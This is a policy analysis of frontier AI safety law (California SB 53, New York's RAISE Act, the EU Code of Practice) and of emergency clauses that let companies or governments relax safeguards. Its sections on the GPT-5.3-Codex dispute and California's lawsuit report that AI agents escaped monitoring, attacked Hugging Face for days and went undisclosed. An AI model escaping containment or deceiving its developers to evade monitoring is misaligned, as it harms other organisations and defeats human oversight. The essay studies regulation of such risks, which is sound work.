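SB 53 does not forbid a framework clause that lets a company relax its safeguards when a competitor is careless. The law requires the framework to describe how the company applies safeguards, and that description can include such a clause. A company that uses the clause when its conditions are met counts as following its framework.

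A clause would be easier to enforce in a framework required by law than in a voluntary document. If OpenAI's clause were in a framework covered by SB 53, for example, the Attorney General could seek a penalty when the company ignored one of the clause's conditions.

The law does limit one kind of comparison. Its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out information that a model gives if the public can already get it in much the same form from "a source other than a foundation model". A company may therefore disregard the danger of a model that repeats a textbook, but not the danger of an answer merely because a rival's chatbot also gives it. Without the words "other than a foundation model", each company could have cited the others' models to take its own outside the law. The limit applies to what counts as a catastrophic risk and does not set how much of that risk a company may accept.

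### New York's weaker second version

The initial version of New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, would have prohibited developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which included the death or serious injury of 100 people. The ban would still have applied if a competitor acted carelessly or the developer changed its own framework.

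Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after the legislature's leaders agreed to amend it. The amended Act drops the ban and follows SB 53 closely, including the duties to comply with a published framework and to explain material changes. A company may therefore write a clause on rivals, use it on its own terms, or amend its framework shortly before a release. New York requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days. New York's penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it is still untested.

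Even so, more states are adopting laws that hold developers to their own frameworks. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state to enact a law on frontier developers' transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The case for the California model is that regulators do not yet know which safeguards work, and a fixed rule could soon be out of date. Companies can improve their frameworks faster than a legislature can improve a statute. But companies can also weaken their frameworks just as fast, and they take on more legal risk the more they promise. New York's original ban would have set a minimum standard, although a court would have had to decide what the vague term "unreasonable risk" meant.

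### The EU Code of Practice

The EU AI Act goes further than the American laws because it requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, whatever their frameworks promise. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to do this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A provider that does not sign must show the European Commission another way that it meets the Act's requirements. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

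Signatories to the Code write a framework with tiers of risk and go ahead with a model only if they find the remaining risk acceptable. The Code does not forbid a clause about rivals' conduct, but a rival's carelessness does not by itself make a risk acceptable. A signatory could try to define "acceptable" by comparison with other models, but it would have to defend that definition to the Commission's AI Office, which could reject it.

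Developers can also consider rivals' models in the ordinary risk assessment. The Code directs signatories to gather information from outside their own tests, for example by analysing what other models on the market can do. Such an analysis is a sensible way to work out what attackers already have, but it leaves the same opening as OpenAI's ordinary judgement about safeguards.

The Code has its own clause on rivals in its security commitment, which exempts any model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. A thief gains little by stealing a model if a better one is free, so the exemption covers the kind of danger for which the argument about marginal risk works best. Outsiders can also check that the better model exists. The word "capabilities" is a weakness, because a model can be worse than its free competitor in general and still be better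 at designing a virus. A company should compare the two on the dangerous ability in question, but the exemption does not clearly require this. The Act's own security duty still applies to exempt models.

Two other provisions relax the Code's normal procedure. One of them concerns the report on a model's safety that a signatory must normally give the AI Office by the time it releases the model. The signatory may deliver this report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers that the signatory is acting in good faith and the signatory immediately provides an interim report with its reasons for going ahead. This lets the public use a model before the regulator has the full evidence, but the delay is short, the company can't approve it alone, and the most important part of the report still arrives on time.

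The other provision covers "similarly safe or safer" models. A company can do less testing if its new model resembles a reference model that has already been through the full assessment, or that was on the market before the Code. The new model must show no materially different ways of causing harm, score no higher on relevant tests of dangerous abilities, and have no known difference that could materially raise the risk. It can then do without outside evaluators, for example. (A company may also go without them if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty.)

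A reference model can belong to another company if the signatory knows enough about it, which in practice probably means that its weights are public. The signatory must also have no reason to think that the reference model's risk is unacceptable, so a careless rival's model is a poor choice. The main danger is that each model in a series could be "similar" to the one before while the last is quite different from the first.

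Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the safety report on its most capable models. It will not consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model is similarly safe or safer. If the planned release is delayed, the second exception could leave the current model's report out of date.

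As in California, a signatory may amend its framework just before a release. But it must give the AI Office the new version within five business days, explain the change and ensure the framework remains at least state of the art. A company that deleted a useful safeguard to meet a launch date would struggle to satisfy the last condition.

| Question | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
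|---|---|---|---|
| May a developer write a clause on rivals? | Yes | Yes | Not forbidden |
| May it use the clause? | Yes, on the clause's own terms | Yes, on the clause's own terms | Only if the remaining risk is acceptable, which the Commission can dispute |
| May it amend just before a release? | Yes; text and reasons due within 30 days | Yes, with published reasons | Yes; text due at the AI Office within five business days |
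| Who can penalise a breach? | The Attorney General, up to $1 million per violation | The Attorney General, up to $1 million, then $3 million | The Commission, under the AI Act, up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |

### Separate documents for the law

OpenAI and Anthropic have each responded to these laws by writing a legal framework separate from their better-known safety policies. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 and said that it applied relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework to specific regulatory duties (OpenAI, 2026). The new document is OpenAI's official framework under SB 53. It is also the public summary of the framework that the EU Code requires, so the AI Office may see provisions that the public cannot.

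The Frontier Governance Framework makes no exception for the conduct of rivals. If a model's remaining risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI will not deploy it without further safeguards. On this point the legal text is stricter than the Preparedness Framework. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable through "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", which leaves it wide discretion. It lists market analyses among the evidence, as the Code does, so rivals could still influence the decision.

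OpenAI's legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, also leaves out some of the company's firmest promises. Its highest tier for cyberattacks describes almost the same abilities as the Critical threshold in the Preparedness Framework, but it does not repeat the duty to halt development at that level. It does imply that a model's risk must be acceptable before OpenAI approves further development.

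Elsewhere, the law has made OpenAI cover more. A year after OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, it included harmful manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework because the EU Code requires it. So far OpenAI has given little detail on this risk, calling its approach "exploratory" and setting no capability levels for it.

Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. Anthropic's current Responsible Scaling Policy describes itself as "our voluntary framework" and says that the company deals with SB 53's definitions in separate compliance frameworks. Appendix A, which makes some of the company's duties depend on its competitors, is part of the voluntary policy.

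OpenAI and Anthropic have reasonable grounds for keeping their voluntary frameworks separate from their legal compliance documents. SB 53 covers incidents with just over 50 deaths, while OpenAI's Preparedness Framework concerns thousands of deaths and Anthropic's policy mainly concerns threats to civilisation. A single document would have to serve several legal definitions and change whenever a law did. Companies might also promise less if every ambitious goal exposed them to a penalty. Anthropic's voluntary policy is stricter than SB 53 on one point. It requires the company to publish a revision by the day it takes effect, while SB 53 allows up to 30 days afterwards.

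The public mostly reads and debates the documents that are hardest to enforce. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards because of a rival without meeting the conditions its Preparedness Framework sets, or failed to halt development of a Critical model, it would break that framework but not necessarily the one it has named under SB 53.

SB 53 still applies in part to the voluntary documents, despite the separation. It forbids misleading statements in any document about how a company manages catastrophic risk, so a company that advertises a voluntary safeguard and does not use it could face a penalty, though it could plead good faith. The Attorney General could also argue that the Preparedness Framework is a framework under SB 53, because the law's definition covers any documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, whatever their title. OpenAI has made that argument a little easier by writing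 that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices" and by referring readers to the Preparedness Framework for details on how it governs releases. However, SB 53 requires "a" framework, which suggests that a company may choose which document serves as its framework under the law.

In Europe, it matters less which document contains a company's promise, because the Commission can examine whether the company has actually reduced the risk.

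### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over SB 53 came five weeks after the law took effect, before OpenAI had published its separate legal framework. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its Preparedness Framework and therefore the law. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the group found no sign of the safeguards against a misaligned model that the framework requires at that level.

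OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It said these safeguards were necessary only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. According to OpenAI, its tests and experts had found none in GPT-5.3-Codex. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. It acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests.

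Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, answered that the wording did not look ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have resolved any ambiguity before the release. The Midas Project's criticism is the better one, because a company that is allowed to interpret a rule at the time it applies it has nearly as much freedom as one that is allowed to amend the rule.

Under SB 53, however, the difference between explaining and amending may hardly matter. If OpenAI had rewritten the sentence the day before the release and published its reasons, it would probably have complied. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed. The case would depend on whether the old text, read fairly, required the safeguards. OpenAI's good faith would not be a defence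 to the alleged violation, but it would help against a charge of misleading the public.

OpenAI could also argue that duties attached to High models did not strictly apply. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card, it wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold and was treating it as High as a precaution. A regulator should be wary of punishing a company for a cautious classification, since that would give other companies a reason to wait for proof. But OpenAI had announced that it was activating the safeguards for that level, so readers could expect all of them.

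The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and it does not appear to have brought a case over the release. The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, quoted Johnston's objection that a model that attacked another company for days plainly had long-range autonomy. Calvin asked whether OpenAI disputed that the model was Critical, and whether it would have adequate safeguards before proceeding. By then, OpenAI had separated the document containing the duty to halt from its legal framework.

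### California's suit of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The title page of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53.

The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A public nuisance interferes with rights shared by a community. The state alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate containment or monitoring, ignored signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its precautions. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly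 disclosed only 27.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The court has not yet decided whether the state's allegations are true.

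California has good reasons to prefer the older laws. SB 53 provides for a penalty, whereas the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. SB 53's reporting duty also fits the July attack badly. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI may therefore have had no duty under SB 53 to report many of the 80 incidents.

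The penalties are harder to compare because they depend on how a court counts violations. The Unfair Competition Law allows $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, so if a court counted each of 80 incidents once, the total would be $400,000. But courts can also count each misleading communication as a violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, under this law and a related one, for how it marketed pelvic implants.

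For companies that keep two frameworks, the most important allegation is that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" while assuring the public that it was careful. If the state wins on this point, a voluntary policy will carry legal risk in California whether or not it counts as a framework under SB 53. A breach of SB 53 might also violate the Unfair Competition Law, because an "unlawful" practice under that law can be a breach of another statute. SB 53 expressly preserves duties and remedies under other laws.

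The suit does not test a clause on rivals, because OpenAI has not cited a competitor to defend its July tests. Pusateri came closest by replying that every major laboratory has the same problem, but that is an argument about fairness, not a claim that the company was entitled to lower its safeguards.

Private groups are trying the same law against several developers at once. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which the consumer group Public Citizen and two other organisations joined, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. An order against all of them would weaken the argument that a careful company loses by acting alone. Unlike the state, a private party can sue under this law only if it has lost money or property through the practice it challenges.

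### Federal pre-emption and changes to SB 53

Congress could override state AI laws by passing a federal law. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute.

One of two proposals under discussion in 2026, a House draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The article also reported a safety group's objection that the draft did too little about advanced AI. A three-year limit is better than none, but Congress could extend it, and companies would meanwhile follow whatever federal rules replaced the state ones.

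The Senate draft would put more in place of the state laws it overrode. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a plan to override state AI laws but give developers a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. The government could then stop a release that a company's own framework allowed, so the company's clause on rivals would matter much less. Neither draft appears to have become law by early December. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the differing state laws to survive November's midterm elections but thinks the election result could lead to a federal standard.

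The courts could weaken SB 53 sooner. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is challenging another California law, AB 2013, which makes companies summarise their training data, on the grounds that it violates the company's right to free speech. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports legal experts' concern that an appeals court ruling could undermine transparency laws in general. SB 53's duty to publish a framework would then be vulnerable. The duty to comply with one might survive, since the law's parts are severable, but outsiders could no longer read the rules the company had to follow.

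In August, the same week it explained its slowdown in training, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to improve cybersecurity throughout a model's development. OpenAI presented the amendments as a step towards a national standard, but California does not appear to have adopted them. They would address the failure that led to the Hugging Face attack. They would also put these duties in the statute, so a company could not delete them the day before a release.

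## What became of emergency clauses in older laws

The clauses in AI laws and company frameworks are too new for anyone to know whether the departures they allow will end. There is no known authorisation under Article 46 of the EU AI Act, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have invoked its clause on rivals. Governments have used similar clauses in other laws for much longer.

| Clause | Time limit | What happened |
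|---|---|---|
| EU emergency authorisation of pesticides | 120 days | Several countries granted new ones year after year |
| US national emergency | One year unless renewed | The oldest dates from 1979 |
| French AI video surveillance | 31 March 2025 | It lapsed, came back, and may now run until the end of 2030 |
| Pandemic derogations from the European Convention on Human Rights | None in the treaty | Most ended within months |
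| EU derogation for medical devices | None for permission in one country | Many manufacturers had good reason to finish the normal check |

Among five well-known cases, the departures that lasted longest all had a fixed time limit. This suggests that an expiry date matters less than who can renew the departure and whether they benefit from it. Five cases can't prove that time limits are useless, though, and legislators may be more likely to set one where they expect trouble.

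### Banned pesticides, 120 days at a time

Under EU law, a member state may let farmers use a pesticide that lacks normal approval for up to 120 days if there is "a danger which cannot be contained by any other reasonable means" (quoted in Lythgo and Gardi, 2021, *Emergency authorisations of neonicotinoid pesticides 2020-21*). The state must immediately inform the European Commission and the other member states. The Commission can ask the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to review the case, and can then forbid the state from repeating the authorisation. As written, this is stricter than Article 46, which has no maximum period or rule on renewal.

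The best-known dispute concerns neonicotinoids, insecticides that can harm bees and that seed companies often coat onto seeds. The EU restricted three of them in 2013 and banned their outdoor use in 2018. Seven states granted emergency authorisations for neonicotinoids in 2017, according to EFSA's *Neonicotinoids*. After the outdoor ban, EFSA reviewed 17 emergency authorisations from 11 states for sugar beet alone, covering 2020 and 2021. The campaign group Pesticide Action Network Europe counted 236 emergency authorisations for banned pesticides of all kinds between 2019 and 2022.

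The 120-day limit did little to stop this because farmers sow sugar beet once a year. They need the coated seed to be legal only while they buy and sow it, so one authorisation covers a whole season. The government can grant another the next spring because the rule doesn't limit the number of authorisations.

Agence Europe's *Bee-killing neonicotinoids* reported that EFSA found all 17 of the emergency authorisations it assessed to be justified. Growers either had no good alternative or risked making the pests resistant to the alternatives they had. But a pest that threatens the crop most years is a normal part of growing beet. If the ban costs too much in normal years, the EU should consider changing it. Governments could avoid that debate by treating each spring as a new emergency.

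The Commission sometimes intervened. According to Agence Europe, it acted against Romania and Lithuania, which had repeatedly granted authorisations that EFSA considered unjustified. This check applied only where alternatives existed.

Opponents of pesticides challenged six Belgian authorisations, according to Agence Europe's *Belgium condemned for misuse of emergency derogations for pesticides banned in EU*. On 19 January 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-162/21, *Pesticide Action Network Europe ASBL and Others v État belge* (2023), that a state cannot use the emergency clause in EU pesticide law to allow seeds treated with a product when the EU has expressly banned the sale and use of those seeds. The Court relied partly on the law's stated priorities, which put health and the environment above crop production. States can still use the clause for unapproved products that the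 EU has not expressly banned.

Within a month of the ruling, officials from 24 member states met the European Commission to discuss it, according to the Commission's *Informal Technical Meeting on emergency authorisations* (2023). The ruling also led France to drop its plan for a derogation in 2023. France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, then declared the French derogations for 2021 and 2022 illegal, according to its *Neonicotinoids*, but farmers had already harvested both crops.

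The ruling did not bind the United Kingdom, which had left the EU. Four days after it, the UK government allowed a banned neonicotinoid on English sugar beet for the third year in a row, which The Wildlife Trusts criticised in *UK government allows ‘emergency’ use of banned bee-harming pesticide* (2023). The government allowed it again in 2024, but a new government refused in January 2025. The British permissions included a useful condition that farmers could use the treated seed only if a scientific forecast of crop disease exceeded a set level. In 2021 the forecast fell just below that level, so the permission went unused.

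Beet growers are few and well organised, and they gained directly from each renewal, while the harm to bees was spread widely. The growers still stood to gain from exceptions after they lost in court, and in 2025 the French parliament voted to allow them for acetamiprid, a related insecticide that France bans but the EU still permits. The Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, struck that provision down.

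Article 46 closely resembles the pesticide clause, but it covers AI systems that have not finished their safety review, whereas a banned pesticide has already failed its review. An AI provider should eventually pass or fail, which gives the derogation a natural end that the pesticide authorisations lacked. The danger is that a regulator could keep issuing new authorisations for a system whose assessment never finishes. A challenger could then use C-162/21 to argue that a court should read the clause in light of the law's main purpose.

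### National emergencies in the United States

Some American national emergencies remained in effect after their causes had ended, before Congress passed the law that now governs them. Little writes on the History channel's website that a Senate committee formed in 1973 found four still in effect, including President Roosevelt's bank emergency of 1933. Congress ended all four through the National Emergencies Act of 1976.

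The Act lets the president declare an emergency by public notice, which activates special powers in other laws. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* explains that each declaration ends after a year by default and that Congress has a procedure for ending one sooner. But the president can renew a declaration by publishing a short notice.

Presidents have routinely renewed national emergencies. Published counts of those now in force range from 43 to 51. The oldest, over Iran's seizure of American hostages, began on 14 November 1979. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) shows its 46th renewal in November 2025. The same list includes a second Iranian emergency, from April 1980. President Carter revoked its prohibitions in January 1981 but left the emergency in effect.

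Congress rarely ends an emergency, because doing so requires either the president's agreement or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto. The 1976 Act originally let the two houses end an emergency by a vote that the president could not veto. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in a case about a different law that such votes were unconstitutional, and Congress replaced them with an ordinary resolution, which a president can veto. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end the emergency President Trump had declared at the Mexican border, and Trump vetoed both resolutions. Congress did end the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, but President Biden signed that resolution and had already planned to let the emergency end a month later.

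Many members of Congress also don't want to end these emergencies. Most of the emergencies support sanctions on foreign governments, companies or individuals under a 1977 law that requires a declared emergency. If the emergency over Iran lapsed, so would the sanctions that depend on it. The long list of emergencies therefore partly reflects a badly designed sanctions law, which makes presidents call a lasting foreign policy an emergency. Supporters of the sanctions can reasonably say that the label does little harm, but it also gives presidents powers that Congress might not have granted for a permanent policy.

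Courts have been more willing to rule on which powers a declared emergency allows than on whether the emergency exists. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 did not authorise President Trump's tariffs, but it left in place the emergencies he had declared to impose them.

This history is most relevant to the Pentagon's waivers for autonomous weapons, which have no fixed end date. A one-year limit would probably change little if the official who granted a waiver could also renew it. Congress could object to a renewal, but it could force the Pentagon to stop only by passing a law or cutting off funding, and the president could veto either bill.

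### France's Olympic video experiment

In May 2023 France passed a law for the 2024 Olympics that let AI software analyse live images from security cameras. The software alerts operators to events such as a crowd forming or someone entering a closed area. The law ruled out facial recognition. Parliament called the measure an experiment, so it was not strictly an emergency clause, but like one it allowed a practice for a limited time and on stated grounds. Police and transport operators could use the software only at large or vulnerable sporting, recreational and cultural events, with a permit lasting at most one month. The experiment was due to end on 31 March 2025.

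The law also required an independent evaluation, which was the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images* (January 2025). Operators had tested the software at about 30 events and 70 places, with some 800 cameras, for around €886,000. The software was generally satisfactory at detecting intrusions, movement in the wrong direction and dense crowds, but very poor at detecting fires and people who had fallen. Its alerts led to very few interventions, and the committee called its practical value "limited but real". The committee found that the experiment had not infringed civil liberties, and left politicians to decide whether to end, extend or keep the system.

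The Sénat, the upper house of parliament, decided that the results were too limited to justify either keeping the system permanently or abandoning it, and saw several reasons to extend the trial. This is a weakness of temporary laws that depend on an evaluation. Good results support keeping the system and unclear results support a longer trial, so only clearly bad results would end it. A short trial seldom produces clear results.

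Parliament first tried to extend the experiment through a bill on transport security. In April 2025 the Constitutional Council rejected the extension because it was unrelated to the original bill, as La Quadrature du Net (2025), a French digital rights group, noted in a later court submission. The Council did not object to the surveillance itself, so parliament only needed to put the extension in a related bill.

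The bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics in the French Alps was more suitable. Its rapporteur, the member guiding it through committee, told the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, that the proposed extension would end before those Games, and thought this was right because an experiment is not meant to drag on.

In July 2026 the government nevertheless asked to continue the experiment until 31 December 2030 and to extend it from events to buildings and public places at particular risk. A committee had removed the proposal from a new security bill, and the interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, asked deputies to restore it. The Assemblée nationale's *Première séance du vendredi 10 juillet 2026* (2026) records the debate, in which he said the software only helped operators notice unusual movements.

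Roger Vicot, an opposition deputy, replied that in the trial the software had mistaken car headlights for fires and homeless people for abandoned objects. He proposed limiting the software to the three tasks it did well. His compromise was sensible because it would have used the evaluation to narrow the experiment. Other deputies objected that French experiments always become permanent. Michaël Taverne of the far-right National Rally, who supported the police on most of the bill, also said this kind of surveillance must not become the norm.

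The final law kept the extension. According to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), the law also lets the authorities issue permits for up to three months and renew them for as long as the threat persists. A place can qualify because it is permanently exposed to terrorism or serious violence, so for some stations or monuments the threat may never end. The group opposes the law, but the wording supports this concern. RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026) reported that the Constitutional Council upheld most of the law on 14 August.

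The expiry date had some effect. It forced the government to return to parliament, led to a public evaluation and left a period when the police had no legal basis for using the software. But every organisation that had used the software wanted to keep it, and the people on camera had no comparable lobby. The same could easily happen with live facial recognition under the AI Act, because each country needs its own law to allow it and can keep widening that law up to the limits in Article 5.

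### Derogations during the pandemic

Most governments that derogated from the European Convention on Human Rights during COVID-19 later ended their derogations. The Council of Europe's *Derogations Covid-19* collects the notices that governments sent under Article 15. Ten of the organisation's 47 members sent one during the first wave, in March and April 2020, to cover limits on rights such as free movement and assembly. At least seven later withdrew their notices, most within a few months. Albania was among them, although the Council of Europe's *Informal Chronology of Derogations Under Article 15* (2022) gives no end date for its notice. Georgia was the main exception, and was still extending its derogation in 2021.

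The best explanation is probably that lockdowns reduced governments' tax revenue by closing shops and made voters impatient by keeping them from their families. In many countries, the government also had to ask parliament every few weeks to renew the domestic state of emergency. No organised group gained from lockdowns as beet growers gained from treated seed.

Governments also gained little by derogating. Many of the 37 members that did not derogate imposed similar lockdowns, relying on the Convention's ordinary limits on rights. A country could therefore have restrictions without a derogation, or keep them after its derogation ended.

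France's response to terrorism is a warning that emergency powers can outlast a derogation. France derogated after the Paris attacks of November 2015, extended its state of emergency six times and ended it in November 2017. Just before it ended, parliament put milder versions of several emergency powers into ordinary law, including police searches of homes. Those provisions were due to expire at the end of 2020, but parliament extended them and then made them permanent in 2021.

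A useful test for AI emergency clauses is how much of the burden falls on whoever invokes them. A police force that runs facial recognition at a station bears little of the burden on passengers, and once it has bought the system, another week of scanning costs little. It therefore has less reason to stop than a government has to end a lockdown.

### Medical devices

Article 59 of the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices is the older clause most similar to Article 46. It lets a national regulator allow a specific device into use before its conformity assessment if this is in the interest of public health or of patients' health or safety. The permission applies only in that country, though in exceptional cases the Commission can extend it to the whole EU for a limited period. The regulator must inform the Commission and other member states unless the permission is for a single patient. AI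 that counts as a medical device falls under Article 59 rather than Article 46.

The EU brought Article 59 into effect in April 2020, a year before most of the regulation, so that regulators could use it during the pandemic. Regulators had similar powers under older rules. In February 2021, for example, Germany's regulator allowed three coronavirus tests for home use before their manufacturers had completed the normal assessment. Such permissions became less important as manufacturers obtained ordinary certificates for home tests. There appears to be no published count of derogations across the EU, so it is hard to tell how typical this was.

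Manufacturers have a commercial reason to complete the assessment instead of relying on this kind of derogation, because permission under Article 59 normally covers only one national market and a completed assessment lets them sell across the EU. The same incentive should apply under Article 46 to a company that wants customers in several countries. It will be weaker for a company that builds a system for one national police force and has no plans to sell it elsewhere.

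Article 59 later gained a use unrelated to the pandemic. Notified bodies could not reassess older products quickly enough under the 2017 rules, and certificates began to expire. In March 2023 the EU postponed the deadlines to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device. The postponement also revived some certificates that had already expired, including those of devices with an Article 59 derogation from a national regulator. A derogation from one country could therefore help a manufacturer sell an older device throughout the EU for several more years, provided the manufacturer applied for a new assessment in time.

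This was reasonable, because hospitals might otherwise have lost devices they relied on. But it shows that a derogation can last longer than its own terms suggest if lawmakers later build on it. The AI Act has the same shortage of notified bodies and has already had one postponement. If a second postponement comes after regulators have begun to use Article 46, the systems they have authorised will be obvious candidates for special treatment.

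### Studies across countries

Individual cases may be misleading, so comparisons across many countries are useful. In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), the political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016. They found that democracies were 75% more likely to erode in years with a state of emergency than in years without one.

The figure does not prove that emergencies cause the decline, because a country in serious trouble is more likely both to declare an emergency and to become less democratic. Statistical controls can only partly separate the effect of the emergency from the effect of the trouble that led to it. The figure also does not mean that most emergencies do lasting damage, since a 75% increase in a small risk can still be a small risk.

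About nine in ten constitutions contain emergency provisions. *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022), by the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt, compares what happened after natural disasters in countries whose provisions differed, taking the severity of each disaster into account. More people died where the constitution gave the executive more additional power in an emergency, although Bjørnskov and Voigt had expected stronger powers to save lives. Human rights also suffered more where an emergency was easier to declare.

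Their preferred explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. But countries with weak public services may be more likely to have written strong emergency powers into their constitutions, in which case the powers would not have caused the deaths. The human rights result fits the American and French cases better, because in those cases too, how easy a power is to use or renew seems to matter.

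Both studies concern emergencies that affect a whole state. A regulator that approves one unfinished AI system does not gain power over parliament or the press, so the size of these effects does not apply to Article 46. There appears to be no similar study of emergency clauses in product regulation. The pesticide authorisations would be a good place to start one.

### Where the comparison fails for companies

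The older cases are a better guide to AI laws than to company policies, because no court or parliament renews OpenAI's clause on rivals or Anthropic's Appendix A. In each older case, somebody outside the party using the clause could at least try to end its use. Campaigners took Belgium to court, Congress voted against a president, and a French committee removed an extension that the government then had to defend in public.

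An expiry date would not solve this by itself. If OpenAI's clause lapsed after a year, its chief executive could renew it, just as presidents renew the emergency over Iran. Anthropic sometimes needs approval from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is a stronger check, but the company's Board could remove that requirement.

A developer's incentives resemble those behind the pesticide authorisations more than those behind the lockdowns. Weaker safeguards may bring it more customers and lower costs, and restoring them would annoy people used to the less restricted model. Investors and staff with shares gain from the departure, and they are much closer to the decision than the people it might harm. A company is in a worse position than the Belgian government, which authorised pesticides for beet growers, because the company both approves the departure and benefits from it.

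Companies face some consequences that governments can avoid. Customers can leave, employees can resign, and a court may order damages if a model causes harm. The slowdowns at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 suggest that commercial pressure does not always determine what companies do.

It would also be harder to find out how long a company's departure lasted. Researchers can count American emergencies because each renewal appears in an official journal, and EFSA could review the pesticide authorisations because governments had to report them. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge an adjustment to its safeguards, but its clause does not require further notice while the adjustment continues or when it ends.

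## How to write an emergency clause that ends

Both the pesticide authorisations and the American national emergencies had time limits, but the governments that wanted these exceptions could renew them. An emergency clause has to specify who decides whether the exception is renewed, as well as how long it lasts.

### An outside check on the trigger

Defining the emergency more strictly is the simplest change, but it may do little by itself. The American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman warned in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) that because "lawyers are cheap", a president can always find good ones to stretch a definition, and that a frightened public will care more about the danger than the wording. A definition matters more when the president has to persuade a legislature, because its members can cite the text as a reason to refuse.

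The same is true of OpenAI's clause on rivals. "Rigorously confirm" sets a demanding standard, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that standard. If an outside assessor had to confirm the trigger, the assessor could cite that wording as grounds to refuse.

Outside review takes time, and the reviewer may know too little to disagree. European judges have usually accepted governments' claims that an emergency exists. The reviewer therefore needs some evidence that does not come from the party asking for the exception.

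### Expiry dates

An expiry date requires supporters of an exception to act to keep it, instead of requiring opponents to act to end it. Most of the evidence on expiry dates comes from counter-terrorism laws, and much of it is discouraging.

Britain's power to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely would lapse unless Parliament renewed it. The University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses* (2018) reported that only four members of the House of Lords spoke in the 2003 renewal debate, including the minister proposing the renewal. Only 13 MPs attended the first debate on renewing the law that replaced it, and parliamentary procedure often limits such debates to 90 minutes.

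In 2003, Australia gave its domestic intelligence agency temporary powers to question and detain people. AUSPUBLAW's *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security* (2016) predicted that neither the expiry date nor the official review before it would have much effect, because politics would decide whether the powers were renewed. The agency never used the detention power, but Parliament extended it several times and repealed it only in 2020.

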